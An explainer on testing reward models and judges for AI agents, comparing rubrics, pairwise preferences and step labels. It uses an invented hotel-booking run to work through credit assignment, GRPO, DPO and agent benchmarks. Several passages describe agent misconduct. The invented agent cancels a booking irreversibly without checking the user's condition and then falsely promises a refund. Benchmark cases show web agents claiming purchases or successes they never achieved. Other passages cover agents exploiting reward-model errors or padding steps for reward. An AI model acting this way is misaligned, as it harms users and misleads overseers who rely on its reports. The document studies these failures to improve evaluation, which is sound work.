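# Testing reward models for AI agents: rubrics, pairwise preferences and step labels compared

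## Reward models for agents and three ways to test them

A reward model scores or ranks the behaviour of another model. Reward models became familiar through chat assistants, where they give each answer to a question a numerical score, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with higher scores. Developers now also use reward models for agents, where they score a long chain of actions instead of one answer.

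An agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns by calling tools (a search engine, a booking system, a command line) and reading what they return. A trajectory, or episode, is the full record of one attempt, including all messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A step is one message or action by the agent, usually one tool call. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each message from the agent as one step and treats the user's messages and tool outputs only as evidence about that step.

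Some developers train a reward model specifically for scoring. Others prompt a general language model to do it, and a model used this way is usually called a judge.

### A hotel booking in six steps

One invented task will serve as the example throughout. A user wants to replace a hotel booking. The agent must book a hotel for new dates, and must cancel the old booking only if it is refundable. It is not refundable, but the agent can learn this only by looking up the refund rule. In Run A the agent does the following:

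1. It finds the existing booking.
2. It searches for hotels with the wrong dates and gets an empty result.
3. It searches again with the right dates and gets a list of hotels.
4. It cancels the old booking without checking the refund rule. Nobody can undo the cancellation.
5. It books the new hotel.
6. It promises the user a refund that will never come.

Run B has the same first three steps but succeeds. At step 4 the agent looks up the refund rule and finds that the booking is non-refundable, so it leaves the booking alone. It then books the new hotel and tells the user that the old booking still stands, and why.

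The fourth step makes agent tasks different from the mathematics problems on which researchers first studied this kind of scoring. Fan and colleagues point out that a model solving an equation can often backtrack from an error, but a tool call may send an email or permanently delete a file.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a developer has the agent attempt a task n times, scores every trajectory and keeps the one with the highest score. Given Runs A and B, a good reward model scores B higher. If the agent's tools have real side effects, the attempts need to run in a sandbox, because eight attempts on a live booking system may leave eight bookings.

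Developers can also use scores to filter training data, keeping the good attempts and fine-tuning the agent only on those. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that keeps only sampled solutions with correct answers. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds training on pairs of trajectories, in which the agent learns to make the preferred trajectory more likely and the other less likely.

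In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a reward model or an automatic check scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An error in the reward model does more damage here than in selection, because it affects the agent's later behaviour.

### Outcomes, steps and credit

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Run A gets 0 and Run B gets 1, with no separate score for step 4. A process reward model scores individual steps instead.

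The two can disagree. If the old booking had happened to be refundable, the agent in Run A would have cancelled it just as blindly, but the refund would have arrived and the outcome reward would have been 1. The same thing happens in arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had human annotators check how often a model's reasoning contained a wrong step when its final answer was correct. They report a rate of 12.4% at best for reinforcement learning directly on final answers, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. Outcome and process supervision did about equally well on the final answers.

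The outcome-supervised reward model in that study also predicted, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. These predictions agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness than with the outcome labels used to train the model. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems. Still, a reward model can score each step even if nobody has labelled any steps, so its output is a poor guide to the labels it was trained on.

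Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty as linking a single final reward to the few pivotal decisions that produced it. This gets harder as trajectories grow longer and more complex, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject. An outcome reward also discards partial progress and its timing, as *ProCredit* (2026) notes. For example, in the hotel task, an agent that never found the booking would get the same 0 as the agent in Run A.

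Reinforcement learning needs each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour from the same point. Suppose that after step 3 the agent checks the refund rule half the time and then succeeds in 80% of cases. The other half of the time, it cancels blindly and always fails. Its average success rate from that point is 40%, so checking the rule has an advantage of +0.4 and cancelling blindly has one of −0.4.

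Measuring this at every step would take many extra attempts from every intermediate point, and a widely used algorithm avoids the expense. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

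Every token the agent wrote in that attempt, and so every step, receives this one value. If Run B is the only success in a group of four, each step of Run B gets about +1.73 and each step of Run A about −0.58. The first three steps are identical in the two runs but get opposite signs. When all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. Because GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same prompt, developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than older methods need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

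*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant for process rewards. A process reward model scores the end of each step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end. The variant can credit step 4 differently from step 1, but this only helps if the step scores are reasonably accurate.

### Why the reward model needs a test of its own

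The basic reason to test a reward model is that a system that relies on it is only as reliable as the reward model itself (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). If the reward model favours confident closing messages, best-of-n selection will return trajectories that end with one, as Run A does.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that an agent trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a reward model may also become inadequate as the agent changes during training, so it keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data.

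Judging a reward model by the agent it helps train is slow, and the result also depends on everything else in the training run. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) observed in *RewardBench* that the common evaluations of chat models tested reward models only indirectly. People used preference datasets for direct tests, but human annotators disagreed so often that reward models' accuracy on these datasets could not rise much above 60 to 70%.

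A benchmark tests the reward model directly. Its builders collect trajectories, attach to each a label that they treat as right (the gold label), and count how often the reward model agrees. Two habits of these benchmarks need a word of explanation:

- Builders often include hard negatives, which are flawed trajectories or actions made to look as good as the right one. Run A would do nicely, since it ends with a new hotel and a friendly message.
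- Some report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases. If 90% of steps are correct, a reward model that calls every step correct has 90% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

### Three ways to label the same episode

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. An annotator or a judge checks each one against the trajectory and combines the results into a score. For the hotel task, a short rubric with equal weights might look like this:

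| Criterion | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the right existing booking | 1 | 1 |
| The agent books a new hotel for the requested dates | 1 | 1 |
| The agent cancels the old booking only if it is refundable | 0 | 1 |
| The agent's closing message is accurate about the refund | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Half marks seem generous for a run that cost the user the price of a hotel room. The rubric writer can give the third criterion more weight or require it for any score above zero. Either choice is a judgement about what matters, made before anyone looks at a trajectory.

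A pairwise preference gives much less detail. The annotator compares the two runs and records only that B is better than A, not whether the reason was the cancellation, the false promise or both.

A step label is an absolute verdict on one step. Fan and colleagues use three values: +1 for a step that is correct and moves the task forward, 0 for a neutral or exploratory step, and −1 for one that is incorrect or harmful. Annotators judge a step on the information available to the agent at that point. After an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something independent of it. Applied to Run A, these rules give:

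| Step of Run A | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the booking | +1 | Correct, and the task needs it |
| 2. Searches with the wrong dates | 0 | A slip, but nothing later relies on it |
| 3. Searches with the right dates | +1 | Corrects the slip |
| 4. Cancels without checking | −1 | Breaks the user's condition, with no way back |
| 5. Books the new hotel | +1 | Useful whatever happened to the old booking |
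| 6. Promises a refund | −1 | False, and it builds on step 4 |

The label for step 4 is clear, but annotators could disagree about steps 2 and 5. A strict annotator could give step 2 a −1 because the dates were wrong. The label for step 5 depends on how one reads the rule about later steps. The booking is independent of the cancellation, but an annotator who sees the whole replacement as one piece of work would carry the −1 forward.

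### What is judged, and in what form

Rubrics, preferences and step labels differ in two separate ways, so they don't fall on a single scale from coarse to fine. The annotator may judge a whole trajectory or a single step, and the verdict may take the form of a set of criteria, a comparison or an absolute label. All six combinations are possible, and the hotel task can illustrate each one.

| | Criteria | Comparison | Absolute label |
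|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Run A meets two of four criteria | Run B is better than Run A | Run A failed |
| Single step | Step 4 of Run A: valid tool call, yes; condition checked first, no | After step 3, checking the rule is better than cancelling | Step 4 of Run A: −1 |

The less familiar cells also have real examples. *ARCO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, has a language model write a fixed number of criteria for every step of a trajectory and score the step on each. The step scores must add up exactly to the final reward, so they divide up a known result rather than judge each step's quality independently. A comparison can also concern a single action. Wang and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by the unit they judge, from a single tool call, through one response in its context, to the whole trajectory.

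Rubric scores can also be converted into preferences, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If two responses are scored under the same rubric, the one with the higher score is preferred, so response B with 1.00 beats response A with 0.50. A preference can't be converted back into rubric scores, because knowing that B is better doesn't reveal which criteria A failed. Wang and colleagues build their preference benchmark from rubric scores. Judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5 under a rubric, and the researchers then pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one.

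Step scores can also be converted into a score for a whole run, but not the other way around. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that their reward model gave to each step being correct. If the six steps of Run A received 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.20, the run would score about 0.015. Step 4 would account for most of the fall, but the run's score alone wouldn't show that.

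Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, note that a judge that only compares candidates is awkward to use in training, because the algorithm needs a number for each attempt. A rubric score or an absolute label provides that number directly. With comparisons, developers must first convert wins and losses into scores, or use the preferences to train a reward model that scores each attempt separately.

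### Where the three formats came from

Step labels were first used in mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions to school word problems, which gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. A year later Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 labels (positive, negative or neutral) on 75,000 solutions to harder problems, and tested reward models by best-of-n selection. Their process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat the outcome-supervised one. Because the two models had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison at small scale on identical solutions, and process supervision won again. Preference benchmarks began with chat models. *RewardBench* (2024) was, by its builders' account, the first toolkit for benchmarking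 reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one; the reward model scores the two answers separately, and guessing gives 50%. Some of its mathematics pairs reused OpenAI's step-labelled data, setting a reference answer against a wrong solution from that data. Benchmarks for agents followed from 2025, first with expert rubrics for web agents and preference pairs for multimodal ones, then in 2026 with the trajectory preferences of Wang and colleagues and the step labels of Fan and colleagues. A reader can usually tell whether a line of algebra is right, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of an agent's single action is often unclear and that researchers have had to estimate it from how the episode turned out.

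## What each kind of label can say about a single step

When an episode fails, the most useful thing to know about a step is how much it changed the agent's chance of success. Reinforcement learning has standard measures of this change, so we can compare preferences, rubrics and step labels against them.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards on its steps:

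R(trajectory) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Some definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, but the examples here use γ = 1. The other quantities depend on the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the usual definitions:

- V(s), the value of state s, is the average return from s onwards.
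- Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of action a.

For an agent, the state is usually the whole transcript so far. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the value V(s) is the probability of success from that state.

Suppose that the agent in the hotel task succeeds half the time, which makes it a somewhat better agent than the one in the earlier calculation. A researcher could estimate its chance of success after each step of Run A by restarting it many times from there. With invented figures, the result might be:

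| Step of Run A | Chance of success afterwards | Change | Credit from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before step 1) | 0.50 | | |
| 1. Finds the booking | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2. Searches with the wrong dates | 0.55 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3. Searches with the right dates | 0.70 | +0.15 | −0.50 |
| 4. Cancels without checking | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| 5. Books the new hotel | 0.05 | 0 | −0.50 |
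| 6. Promises a refund | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The 5% chance that remains after step 4 accounts for the possibility that a lenient final check would pass the run if the agent admitted its mistake. The false promise reduces that chance to zero.

The last column is the final reward of 0 minus the average success rate of 0.50. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation. Step 3 helped the most, yet it gets the same credit as the cancellation.

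Outcome rewards contain information about step 3 only when averaged over many runs. Among all runs that begin with these three steps, 70% succeed, so their average credit is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. A developer who has one failed run sees only the −0.50. This averaging is hard in practice because long episodes seldom repeat the same first three steps, let alone the same first thirty.

The changes in value add up to −0.50, the difference between the final result and the starting chance. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to train search agents. It measures progress by the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the known correct answer after each tool call. Because the changes add up to the difference between end and start, an agent can't increase its total reward by making redundant calls. But the wrong call can still get the credit. A search may return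 only a list of links, and the probability of the answer jumps later, when the agent opens one of them. *TRACE* therefore gives each call a share of the progress made over the next few calls, which means the credits no longer add up exactly to the total change. The measure also needs a correct answer in words, which a hotel booking doesn't have.

A change in value also includes luck. Suppose the agent has a 0.70 chance of success and one booking in ten is refundable. A blind cancellation raises the chance to 0.95 if the booking is refundable and lowers it to 0.05 if it isn't. When the agent is lucky, the blind cancellation appears to be worth +0.25. Its advantage averages over both cases and is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.56. Advantage is the better measure of a decision because the raw change only describes what happened in one run.

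### What one preference leaves open

Most methods that learn from preferences assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers Run B to Run A depends on the difference between their returns:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(B) − R(A))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for language models, with R as a sum over everything the model wrote. Training on preferences adjusts the reward model's step rewards until the observed choices become likely.

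Only the totals enter the formula. Suppose Run B has a return of 0, and consider three ways to score Run A:

| | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the cancellation | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Penalty on the false promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Penalty split between them | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

All three give a probability of σ(2), about 88%, that the annotator prefers B. In general, changing a trajectory's step rewards does not affect the likelihood if the changes sum to zero. A reward model that penalizes the wrong step can therefore fit this preference as well as one that penalizes the right step.

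### What many comparisons can recover

More runs can narrow down which step drew the penalty. In a hypothetical Run C, the agent cancels blindly and books the new hotel, but then truthfully tells the user that the money is lost. C has the same return as A if the whole penalty is for the cancellation, and the same return as B if it is all for the false promise.

This reasoning assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards and that each step's reward depends only on the state and the action. Under these assumptions, the blind cancellation must lower the return by the same amount in Run C as in Run A. Christiano and colleagues popularised this way of learning rewards in 2017, using comparisons between short segments of behaviour.

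Even unlimited comparisons leave one kind of ambiguity, and it concerns timing. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state and is zero where episodes end. Potential-based shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change preserves the set of optimal policies in any environment. When γ = 1, this holds because every intermediate Φ in a complete episode is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(start). The total reward of every episode from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

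Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, with unlimited data, determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping, where the potential Φ is the same at every starting state. They also leave the rewards for impossible moves undetermined. In the hotel task, a Φ of 2 immediately after a blind cancellation and 0 everywhere else raises the cancellation's reward from −2 to 0 and lowers the reward for the next action, whatever it is, by 2. Every complete run keeps the same return, so no comparison between complete runs can detect the change.

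This ambiguity doesn't affect the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), because shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s). Preferences over whole trajectories can therefore, in principle, contain enough information to work out how good each action was. However, to turn a model's learned step rewards into advantages, a developer would still need to estimate what follows each action.

Comparing shorter fragments removes most of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues also show that comparisons between all possible fragments, down to single steps, determine the reward for every move that can occur. Both results assume that annotators disagree more often when two returns are close. The rate of disagreement then shows how far apart the returns are, whereas a perfectly consistent annotator's choices would show only which is higher. A dataset with one verdict per pair doesn't contain these rates directly. The researchers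 acknowledge that real data is finite and that people are unlikely to follow the assumed model exactly.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask what finite data can do. Their method takes trajectories with only a total reward and fits a step reward function whose sums match the totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and trains a policy on them. For a new policy, the error in its estimated average return is, with high probability, at most a constant times

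H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of trajectories, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contains it. The researchers conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H. Those factors can still be large. To keep this bound fixed while episodes grow from 6 steps to 60, N must grow a thousandfold, although a bound of this kind may greatly overstate what a real problem needs.

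The bound for preferences is similar but has an extra factor of V·exp(2V), where V is the highest possible return. The exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a far better run almost always wins, so further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is.

Surprisingly, the proof shows that errors on different steps can't simply cancel out. If the learned reward is too high early in a run and too low later, the two errors may cancel in that run. But when many routes pass through the same state, the data combines each opening with many different endings, so the errors will not keep cancelling.

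That argument is much weaker for a language-model agent. If the state is the full transcript, only one sequence of steps leads to each state. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage condition then applies to entire trajectories, which can make it exponentially harder to meet. A reward model can do better only if it treats different transcripts as alike in the respects that matter, for example by recognising a blind cancellation whatever came before it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do this, so I would not treat it as evidence that preferences between long tool-use episodes locate mistakes in practice.

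*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every step's reward has no effect on comparisons between segments of equal length. When episodes vary in length, though, the constant can change what the agent should do. For example, an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal should get there quickly, but if 2 is added to each step's reward, it should never arrive. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding certain extra segment pairs to the data reduces this ambiguity and leads to near-optimal behaviour more often.

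### Whether annotators judge results or decisions

So far we have assumed that annotators compare returns, but they may instead compare how good the agent's decisions were. In the lucky version of Run A, the agent cancels without checking the rule and happens to get a refund. An annotator who judges decisions would prefer a successful run in which the agent checked the rule, while one who judges results would rate the two runs equally.

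Knox and colleagues use regret to model judgements about decisions. A segment's regret is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best available ones. Their preference formula replaces each step's reward with A*(s, a), the advantage of action a in state s when an optimal policy takes over afterwards. A* is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, but that preferences based on summed reward don't always.

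In one of their counterexamples, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. An annotator who always prefers the higher reward ranks the three results the same way in both cases, so you can't tell from the ranking whether the gamble is worth taking. The researchers also collected human preferences in a simple delivery game, and regret predicted these better than summed reward did.

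A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), considers what happens if annotators judge by regret but developers assume they judge by reward. The reward model then learns an approximation of A*, so its step scores are already a form of credit. Using the exact A* as a reward is harmless, because this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as Φ. But learned scores contain errors. If the best action in some state scores above or below 0, loops that return to the same state can matter, since an agent may gain by repeating them.

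Modeling preferences by regret instead of summed reward changes what can be learned from a large set of them, but a single preference still compares only two sums. If the task is deterministic and the runs being compared are complete and start from the same state, the two models give the same probabilities. The choice between them matters most when luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well.

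### Where DPO puts the learning signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent on pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the agent's own probabilities as an implicit reward. For action a in state s this is

β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where π is the agent in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy and β is a positive constant. Write S(B) and S(A) for the sums of these terms over each run. The loss on a pair in which B wins is

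−log σ(S(B) − S(A))

Runs A and B have the same first three steps, with the same tool outputs. Those steps add equal terms to both sums, so they cancel in the difference. The pair therefore gives no direct signal about steps 1 to 3, and the learning signal applies only to what the agent wrote after the runs diverged. Under GRPO, by contrast, those same steps got opposite signs in the two runs.

After the two runs diverge, a single pair doesn't let DPO distinguish between the steps of one run. In the gradient of the loss, every token in the rest of Run A has the same weight, β × σ(S(A) − S(B)), which is β/2 at the start of training if the agent begins as a copy of the reference. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the cancellation, the new booking and the false promise alike. If a pair shared its first five steps and differed only in the closing message, the whole signal would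 fall on that message. How precisely a preference locates a mistake depends heavily on where the two runs branch. Two runs sampled independently may differ from the first message, and then very little cancels between them.

With more pairs, DPO can learn finer distinctions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that its implicit reward can represent any step-by-step reward in the Bradley-Terry model, up to shaping, and that it takes the form of an optimal advantage. They show this working in practice with one kind of qualitative example. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job to a management position. A model trained only on preferences between whole summaries gave low implicit rewards to the altered words and similar rewards to the rest. They call for larger studies.

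Their derivation also assumes that each new state is the old text plus whatever the model just wrote. Tool outputs don't fit this assumption because an outside system writes them. If a tool output is partly random, the credit that DPO assigns to the agent's actions can partly reflect chance.

### Rubric scores have no place in time

A rubric with criteria j = 1, …, m gives a trajectory the score

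score = (w₁z₁ + … + w_m z_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

where w_j is a criterion's weight and z_j is 1 if the trajectory meets it and 0 otherwise. The formula comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Turning the hotel rubric's scores into a preference loses a lot of detail. Its four criteria allow 16 patterns of passes and failures for one run, and so 256 for two runs. With equal weights, B wins in 93 of the 256, and a preference for B doesn't identify which of the 93 occurred. A single run's score can also be ambiguous, since six patterns give 0.50.

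Preferences derived from rubric scores also depend on the rubric's weights. Run C, which cancelled without checking the refund rule but admitted it, meets every hotel criterion except the one about cancelling. Suppose a Run D checks the refund rule and reports honestly, but never books the new hotel. With equal weights, both score 0.75. If the cancellation criterion has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, C falls to 0.50 and D rises to 0.83. Someone who sees only that D beat C can't tell whether the result is due to the agent's behaviour or the rubric writer's choice of weights.

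A failed criterion is more informative about single steps than a lost comparison, because it describes the mistake. In Run A, "cancels the old booking only if it is refundable" clearly points to step 4. Other criteria are harder to tie to one step. If the rubric requires the agent to look up the refund rule at some point, Run A fails because the agent never did, and it could have done so at step 2, 3 or 4. The success of the new booking is also hard to attribute to one step, because the agent completed it at step 5 but only after finding the hotel at step 3.

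To get step rewards from a rubric, a judge has to decide how much of each criterion belongs to each step. If a_jt is the share of criterion j that the judge gives to step t, then

credit for step t = (w₁z₁a₁t + … + w_m z_m a_mt) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

As long as each criterion's shares sum to 1, the step credits add up to the rubric score no matter how the judge splits them among the steps. The matching total that *ARCO* requires therefore doesn't show that the judge assigned blame to the right step.

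### Correct steps and valuable steps

Each step label applies to a specific step, so step labels avoid the attribution problem. However, they measure correctness, which differs from advantage. Steps 4 and 6 of Run A are both labelled −1, but their changes in value are −0.65 and −0.05. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are all labelled +1, with changes of +0.05, +0.15 and 0. Booking the new hotel in step 5 was correct, but it didn't change the value because the run had almost certainly failed by then.

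Step labels can also catch mistakes that the change in value misses. When the blind cancellation happens to bring a refund, the change in value is +0.25, but an annotator who judges the step on the information available at the time would still mark it −1. The false promise at step 6 hardly affected the chance of success, yet a user would want to know about it. A correct set of step labels is a good starting point for finding out what went wrong in one run, but it is weaker for training because the labels are the same size however much each step affected the chance of success.

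Raw labels also lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. To get it, a developer who adds the labels to the outcome reward would need them to have the same sum in every complete episode from a given start. The labels sum to +1 in Run A and, if every step from the fourth onwards earns +1, to +5 in Run B. The better run gets the higher total here, but that won't always happen. An agent that checked eight hotels one at a time and then cancelled blindly could collect eight positive labels and finish with a higher total than Run B, if the annotator counted each check as progress.

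Some labels may still do no harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a wider class of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in one particular environment, and some sets of step labels could belong to it. A developer could also restore the general guarantee by using the running total of the labels as Φ, but the last step would then have to subtract all the reward that the earlier steps had added.

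Changes in value meet the condition by construction, with V as the potential. Jia and colleagues prove a related result for advantages: using the advantage function of any policy, not only an optimal one, as a process reward leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. They also show that this can fail with Q. A likely reason is that rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can encourage needless steps. In the hotel example, every harmless lookup after step 3 would add another 0.70, so the agent could increase its total reward by continuing to look things up.

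Some developers produce step labels from estimated values instead of human verdicts. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, so its score for a partial solution estimates the chance of ending with a correct one. It then locates the first error by comparing the relative change in that score with a threshold. In Run A, the relative fall is 93% at step 4, the cancellation, and 100% at step 6, the false promise, so the false promise would look slightly worse. Marking the first large fall still picks out step 4, but the label doesn't show that step 4 accounted for nearly all of the lost chance.

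## Benchmarks that score whole trajectories with rubrics

Someone has to choose a rubric's criteria before a judge can decide whether a trajectory meets each one. Benchmarks for rubric judges mostly test the judge's decisions. Annotators can check whether an agent met a criterion much more easily than they can establish that it was the right criterion to use.

### Three questions about web agents

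Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, used the same very short rubric for every task. They collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents, which operate a browser by clicking and typing. The agents ran on four language models and attempted 351 tasks, from online shopping to updating schedules on a workplace platform. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and answered three questions about each trajectory:

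- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it loop through actions that made no progress?

A second annotator repeated the annotation for one agent on one set of tasks and, in 89.3% of cases, agreed with the original label on whether the agent had succeeded.

The researchers then tested twelve judges on the same trajectories. Most of them saw the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final state of the browser. The main measure was precision, the share of trajectories a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best precision, at 69.8%. About three in ten of the runs it passed were therefore failures, and a developer who fine-tuned an agent on the passed runs would also be training it on those mistakes.

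The tasks also came with automatic checks, such as comparing the agent's answer with a stored string. These checks had higher precision than the GPT-4o judge, at 83.8%, but found only 55.9% of the real successes, while the judge found 83.1%. In one task, a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent gave the right park in a full sentence, but the check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

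The automatic checks and the GPT-4o judge could also rank agents wrongly. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of tasks and an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under both the automatic checks (29.5% to 25.6%) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%).

A judge's precision depends on how often the agents succeed as well as on its own error rates. Only about 27% of the test trajectories were successes, so a judge had many more failures it could wrongly pass. The GPT-4o judge passed about 13% of the failures. With the same error rates, its precision would have been 86% if the agents had succeeded half the time.

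Balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, doesn't have this problem, and we can calculate it from the published figures for the best judge:

| Question | Trajectories where the answer is yes | Precision | Successes, side effects or loops found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 27% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 85% |
| Side effects | 7% | 7.7% | 91.7% | 58% |
| Repetition | 53% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 85% |

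The judge did poorly on side effects. The figures imply that 72 of the 1,106 test trajectories had them, and that the judge flagged about 850 trajectories, including 66 of the 72. A judge using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged far fewer, but its precision was only 14% and it missed more than half of the side effects. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference between the results for loops and side effects. A loop is visible in the list of actions, while a judge looking for side effects must work out which actions were unnecessary and what harm they might do. The blind cancellation in Run A of the hotel task is a side effect of this kind.

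Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the 2025 scores don't show how well current judges perform. The mistakes Lù and colleagues found by reading the GPT-4o judge's explanations are still worth knowing. In a shopping task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another task, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The agent's promise of a refund in Run A could mislead a judge in the same way.

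### One criterion at a time

Judges in a newer benchmark, RuVerBench, answer a much narrower question, which is whether an agent's output meets a single criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built it from 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*

Of these pairs, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other 843 concern coding trajectories, which average about 49,400 tokens and run to as many as 180 turns. For coding, the judge receives the whole trajectory, including tool calls and their outputs. For research, it receives only the question and the final report, not the searches behind it, so only the coding pairs test how well it judges trajectories.

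The criteria came from four existing datasets with human-written rubrics. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the most up-to-date information without specifying a date. They also removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or combined several independent conditions.

A hired team and an internal group each labelled every pair without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

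kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa is (0.904 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours of skilled work, which they value at roughly $24,500.

The agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore calculate balanced accuracy for each category of criterion and average the results. They tested 18 models. The table compares the best of them with the two groups of annotators:

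| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) |
| Second-best judge | 92.2 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) | 86.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of both human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

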